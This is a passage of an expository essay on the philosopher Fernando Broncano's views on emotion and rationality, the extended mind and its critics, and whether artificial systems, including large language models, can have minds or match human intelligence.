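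Broncano proposes that emotions are representations of this kind. Fear would register a danger and prepare the body to escape, without any judgement in words. It would still be more than a reflex, because its content can affect a person's concepts, and better concepts can make emotions more discriminating. Emotions thus help determine what seems relevant before deliberation begins. Corbí and Prades had identified selecting what is relevant as a weakness of symbolic models, although Broncano does not mention the frame problem in this paper.

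Some of the evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whom both Broncano and García cite. García describes Damasio's patient Elliot, a successful businessman who had surgery to remove a brain tumour and some damaged frontal lobe tissue. Afterwards Elliot still had normal attention and short-term memory, understood business and could list sensible solutions to social problems. But he ignored his friends' advice, went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. After going through his options, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. Strongly emotional pictures did not move him, though he knew they should have. García calls this a bias of "cold thinking".

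Elliot's case doesn't prove that his lack of emotion caused his bad decisions, since the damaged tissue may have served both feeling and planning. Broncano accepts that many such findings may change, but thinks it would be wrong to discuss rationality as if they did not exist.

Broncano allows that a being could deal normally with us without having emotions. His example is Spock from *Star Trek*, who might have evolved without them, and he thinks some real psychopaths may come close. He can also imagine a sociopath who acts on moral maxims, as Kant required, but adds that one could still call such a person's rational systems deficient. He draws no conclusion about machines from these cases.

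Kant held that feelings cannot justify an action. Broncano grants that a feeling may first need to pass the test of deliberation, but he sees no reason to conclude that feeling and reason compete. He also disagrees with the economist Robert Frank, who went to the other extreme. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Frank argued that emotions can get people out of such dilemmas by committing them to cooperate. Broncano replies that this does not make the emotions rational or moral, since terror can also get results, for instance by making employees work harder.

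### Responsibility without full control

The philosopher Carlos Moya objected that we cannot control our emotions the way we control our behaviour. For example, someone who hides his anger is still angry. If emotions are outside our control, it seems unfair to hold anybody responsible for them, and then the norms of rationality do not apply to them.

Broncano answers that the same argument would excuse most of our reasoning. Nobody can check everything that a default inference leaves out, yet we consider ourselves responsible for many such inferences. We write things down, use calculating devices and consult other people to make them more reliable. A man who believes a false football score because his local paper printed it has done nothing wrong, but if the paper is often wrong, we can expect him to change papers. Similarly, a company may be responsible for its safety systems even if it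 could not have prevented a particular accident.

Moya then asked, in private correspondence, what would stop responsibility from extending to things entirely beyond our control. Broncano replies in a footnote that responsibility still depends on control, but on a wider kind that includes preventive action on the systems we rely on from moment to moment. He says he has no room to argue for this, and he does not explain how far such control must extend. The newspaper reader is an easy case, but it is harder to say what we could expect of someone who never had the chance to learn the right emotional responses.

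Rational control would then be largely indirect. A nervous driver cannot decide to stop being afraid at a junction, but he can take lessons that will change how he reacts next year. Broncano says that being rational does not mean always being in control, and that controlling an emotion can be as much of a mistake as letting it loose. It is also not enough to follow one's own reasons faithfully, because the systems that produced the beliefs and desires behind them may be faulty. He returned to the subject in the 2017 book *Racionalidad, acción y opacidad*. Silva Filho (2021) reports in *Racionalidad para los humanos* that Broncano's book ties rationality to the everyday practice of evaluating what other people judge, decide and do.

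## Functionalism, meaning and whether artificial systems can have minds

In 1992 Broncano wrote that he took no position for or against artificial intelligence, and no other statement of his from the 1990s on whether machines can have minds has been found. His fullest discussion of the subject is *Sujeto y subjetividad en la mente extensa* (Broncano 2006), which defends a version of the extended mind, the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mental processes.

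### Why functionalism was a revolution

Broncano calls the twentieth century the century of functionalism's revolution in metaphysics, the study of what kinds of things there are. He thinks functionalists divided up the world in a new way, by function. Sorted this way, an electronic pacemaker belongs with the tissue that sets the heart's rhythm, rather than with other electronic devices such as radios.

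The new classes include everything we describe in terms of its design. Broncano lists artefacts, information-processing systems, living things and the systems that make up the mind. Mental functions differ from the rest because they carry symbolic contents and are open to interpretation.

If function determines what belongs to a mind, being inside the skull may matter as little as being made of nerve cells. This is why Broncano thinks the most important consequence of functionalism may be a new view of human identity. At the end of the paper, he cautions that functionalism has erased the border between the natural and the artificial, but not the border between describing how something works and saying what it ought to do.

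### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind in a short 1998 article. Their main premise is the parity principle. In Broncano's version, if part of the world works as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process for as long as it does so during the task.

Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he decides to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the museum's address on 53rd Street in his notebook and goes there. A woman with a healthy memory would recall the address instead. In both cases, a desire to see the exhibition and a stored address explain the journey. If the address were stored in Otto's head, we would call it a memory, so by the parity principle the notebook is part of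 his memory while he uses it in this way.

The principle does not specify how alike the two processes must be. In everyday explanations of what Otto does, the notebook does the same job as a memory. A psychologist might object that memories fade and blend, unlike ink on paper. Whether the notebook counts as memory therefore depends on which psychology, folk or scientific, supplies the functional definition of memory, the choice Block had described.

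Broncano divides the process by which a device becomes part of a mind into two steps.

1. **Offloading.** People leave information and tasks to their surroundings. Anyone who wants to ring the gas company looks up the number and does not learn the telephone directory by heart. Broncano says that we do this all the time without noticing. The directory is still only a tool.
2. **Internalisation.** With time and practice, the mind comes to respond to some of these aids automatically, without first considering whether they are reliable. The aid is then a prosthesis. Broncano compares it to a pair of glasses, which completes a bodily function from outside the body.

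Most people who consult a diary first want to remember something and then work out where they wrote it down, but Otto uses his notebook as directly as other people use their memories. Broncano concludes that we can find out how far a person's mind extends only by looking at that person's history. A phone, for example, might be a prosthesis for one owner and a tool for another.

Automatic use cannot be enough to make a device part of the mind, since people flick light switches without thinking and nobody counts those as part of it. The device must also carry information that guides what the person does. But a driver may read a speedometer automatically and be guided by it, so Broncano needs a further condition to say where the mind stops.

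### Intrinsic and derived content

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that notebooks have the wrong kind of content. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, because they mean something only through the way people use and interpret them. Intrinsic content is content that a state has without borrowing it from an interpreter or convention. Their argument, as Broncano reports it, has two premises:

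1. A process is cognitive only if it involves states with intrinsic content.
2. Notebooks, texts and computers have only derived content. Written numerals, for example, stand for numbers because of social agreements.

Therefore notebooks, texts and computers are not parts of cognition.

Adams and Aizawa treat the location of cognition as an empirical matter. They accept that some bodily functions can take place partly outside the body. Hens, for instance, eat droppings in which bacteria have already begun to break down the proteins. But Adams and Aizawa think cognition is more like muscle contraction, which happens only in muscles. Cognition could occur outside the brain, but as far as we know it does not.

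Broncano detects the spirit of John Searle's criticism of artificial intelligence behind this objection. If a computer stores concepts only insofar as people use it, the argument counts against present machines having minds of their own as well as against Otto's notebook. It would not rule out future machines having minds, because Adams and Aizawa do not say that only brains could have intrinsic content.

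Broncano replies that their argument assumes a deep division between the natural and the artificial, which human evolution does not support. Our ancestors evolved in surroundings already full of culture. The ability to think about representations developed together with those surroundings and led to an understanding of other minds and to conventions, including language. The ability to plan developed together with stone toolmaking. Children still need other people around them while their brains mature to acquire meanings. Our mind is therefore in a sense already an artificial product, and no original moment ever separated intrinsic from derived content.

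Even if this history is correct, it does not refute the objection. Many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept animals, so their digestion is also partly a product of culture, but a gut that breaks down milk sugar still differs from a vat in which a cheesemaker does it. Similarly, Adams and Aizawa need only a difference in what the two kinds of content depend on now. If everyone forgot how to read, the marks in the notebook would mean nothing to anyone, but Otto could still recognise his sister's face. The lack of an original moment also proves little, since day and night differ even though no exact minute separates them.

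The history makes it harder to claim that human thoughts do not depend at all on social practice. Nobody could believe that a museum is on 53rd Street without the convention of numbering streets. Adams and Aizawa could answer that a thought can be about a convention without getting its content by convention.

Broncano's other, stronger reply relies on the distinction between contents and their vehicles. In an example he takes from Daniel Dennett, the brain can represent one event as earlier than another without processing them in that order, so a vehicle need not have the properties of its content. Contents belong to the person, who understands them but is mostly unaware of the processes that the vehicles belong to. Clark claims only that some of the vehicles can lie outside the skin.

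This shows that the first premise is ambiguous. If every part of a cognitive process must have intrinsic content, single nerve cells would probably not qualify either. If only the process as a whole must have it, Otto and his notebook may qualify together, because Otto's brain supplies the content. Adams and Aizawa could still insist that whatever stores the address must have intrinsic content, as they think a memory in the brain does. The distinction therefore shows that a notebook could be part of a mind, but it does not show that Otto's notebook is part of his.

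### Vega and epistemic authority

Jesús Vega raised a different problem in "Mentes híbridas" ("Hybrid minds"), an article dated 2005 in the Universidad de Málaga reading list and 2006 by Broncano. Vega is concerned with epistemic authority, the standing that entitles someone to accept or reject a claim. We trust other people and instruments because we think they are reliable, but our own judgements have authority because we make them and answer for them. For Vega, a mind is essentially something that can recognise itself as a source of this authority.

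Vega gives three reasons for keeping devices out of the mind. First, Otto has to understand that the marks in his notebook represent something, and the notebook contributes nothing to this understanding. Second, when a calculator gives wrong results because of a physical fault, its user reconsiders the results he accepted and attributes his mistakes to the fault, but he does not hold the calculator to any norm. Third, a person must recognise that he himself takes charge of these evaluations. Vega grants that Otto's memory is in a way spread between his brain and the notebook, but says that Otto alone has the authority.

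Broncano thinks that Vega, like Adams and Aizawa, requires the vehicles to have something that only contents or persons need. He argues that Vega's standard would seem to exclude emotions from the mind, because they process information partly on their own, without recognising themselves as anything. Only conscious thoughts that a person had evaluated would then count as mental, which Broncano considers the essence of Cartesianism.

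Vega could reply that emotions are mental because they belong to someone who can take charge of them. But Otto can also take charge of the contents of his notebook, by checking or crossing out entries. Vega would then need another reason to count the fear as mental but not the notebook. Broncano's 2001 argument about responsibility without full control would support Vega here, but Vega does not use it.

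### Functional integration

Broncano takes the problem of unity most seriously. If the vehicles of thought can be anywhere, it is not clear what makes them parts of one mind. He separates this question from the question of personal identity. We treat babies as persons before their mental capacities have developed, and we still treat people in an irreversible coma as persons after they have lost theirs. Minds and persons therefore have different conditions, although they depend on each other in some respects.

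Broncano describes a mind as a system of control systems that supports intelligent conduct. A factory full of control systems is not a mind, however complex its behaviour, because it lacks the right kind of integration. In an integrated system, the parts coordinate and adjust to one another so that the whole succeeds. He adapts the example of the hens by imagining animals that can eat only droppings. Their digestive system would include the bacteria outside their bodies, because it would be incomplete without them.

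He makes the idea more precise with a distinction borrowed from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. A creature learns about its surroundings through perception and about what is happening to itself through sensation. An integrated mind can tell the two apart. Suppose changes in Otto's notebook directly affect his ability to remember. He would feel no pain, but he might register that something was happening to his memory. If so, Broncano says, Otto's mind is both extended and unified.

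An ordinary notebook might not pass this test. If someone tore out a page during the night, Otto might conclude the next day that something he owned had been damaged, which would be a perception. But people with healthy brains often lose memories without noticing, so a strict version of the test would exclude some of what is in the head. Broncano says he does not know whether Humphrey's criterion is sufficient, and he gives no measure of how much integration a mind needs.

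### What Broncano claims about machines

In 2006 Broncano defends only the claim that a device can be part of a human mind. This is easily confused with two other claims, that a machine can have a mind of its own and that a machine can be conscious. Otto's notebook could be part of his mind without having a mind, just as a pacemaker may be part of a patient's circulation without having a circulation itself. Broncano defends his claim cautiously, saying that in certain situations some external systems could come to meet the criterion of integration.

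His theory allows that a machine could have a mind of its own. He describes a continuum of integrated intelligent systems, and thinks that whether they are unified matters more than whether they reach the level of human minds. He also separates intelligence, which is success in solving problems, from rationality, which involves norms. His example of intelligence without rationality is artificial intelligences that evolved outside human society. He doubts that they could convince human judges in a Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a human being. But these artificial intelligences are hypothetical, and he does not say that anyone could build one.

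He also questions two thought experiments used against functionalism. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for handling symbols and produces good answers in Chinese without understanding them. Block imagined the population of China organised to carry out the functions of a single brain. Broncano asks how many minds there are in each case. The room might contain one mind or two, and China might have one or a thousand million. He thinks we need an answer before we can trust our intuition that something is missing. His question makes the thought experiments less decisive but doesn't refute them, since a critic could count the room as one system and still deny that it understands Chinese.

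Broncano makes no claim about consciousness. He writes that an artificial system could in principle refer to itself in the way Humphrey thinks sensations require, if its designers had it separate information about the world from information about itself. He says he cannot discuss there whether such a being is possible, but notes that Dennett believes it is, given the right design. The separation alone seems too little for consciousness, since a car that monitors both the road and its own engine temperature already separates the two in a simple way.

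For Broncano, functional integration would not be enough to make a machine a subject or a person. Drawing on the philosophers Richard Moran, Robert Brandom and Carol Rovane, he argues that people become subjects by making commitments to others who recognise them as equals. He does not discuss whether a machine could make such commitments.

### Broncano on generative AI

Broncano (2025), in *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, returns to the subject after the arrival of large language models. Although the paper appeared in March 2025, he was writing it at the end of 2023. He asks whether to expect the "singularity", the moment at which machine intelligence overtakes the collective intelligence of humanity, and answers that we should not. One of his reasons is that machines lack the generality of human intelligence, which he divides into four grades:

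- Combining concepts freely. The philosopher Gareth Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. Broncano says that language models appear to manage this, but that we would have to test them on images and physical objects.
- Connecting concepts with skills and emotions, as people do when they judge that only one explanation makes sense.
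- Becoming a subject. This takes metacognition, the ability to judge whether a task is within one's powers, and an order of values. He finds it more than doubtful that machines have metacognition.
- Making experience into a story that connects bodily feeling, other people's intentions, and a past and future.

At the second grade, Broncano emphasises that the brain works through hormones and other chemicals as well as electrical signals. He seems to mean that thought needs the kind of organisation these chemicals make possible, because he goes on to suppose, for the sake of argument, that a machine might achieve it. If he meant that thought needs the chemicals themselves, he would be giving up multiple realisability.

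He also says that brains have a spontaneity that generative machines lack, in that brains dream, ask themselves questions and set themselves problems, while a chatbot depends on its users and trainers. Yet earlier in the paper he calls generative systems spontaneous, and later he says that artificial neural networks organise themselves spontaneously, as biological ones do. He must therefore have a narrower difference in mind. A programmer can easily make a system start work without a prompt, so the difference would be that some problems matter to us. The argument from spontaneity then depends on the claim about values.

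Some of his remarks soon became outdated. He wrote that language models could operate only among digital texts and images under their trainers' control. He also wrote that it would be astonishing to see machines move through open surroundings and solve entirely new problems, which he thought would bring them closer to animals and to us. Models can now control robots and have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. These successes do not show that the models have values or experiences, which his higher grades require.

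The 2025 paper is more sceptical in tone than the 2006 paper, but the two are compatible. In 2006 Broncano asked what makes a mind a single mind, and a machine without a life story might still meet his criterion. In 2025 he asks what it would take to match human intelligence as a whole, so he includes much that he had earlier assigned to subjects and persons. He still thinks of human beings as hybrids of living bodies and artefacts, but his emphasis has changed. In 2006 he was interested in how a device could stop being a mere tool, whereas he now recommends treating AI systems as tools, though intelligent and fairly autonomous ones, within a partnership with people.

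This recommendation has already drawn some disagreement. In *Alienación y teoría de los agentes no humanos de comunicación*, Tagnin (2026) considers the political consequences of recognising technical systems as agents. Tagnin shares some of Broncano's ethical and political concerns but disagrees with him about anthropocentrism and whether technical processes can ever be made fully transparent.
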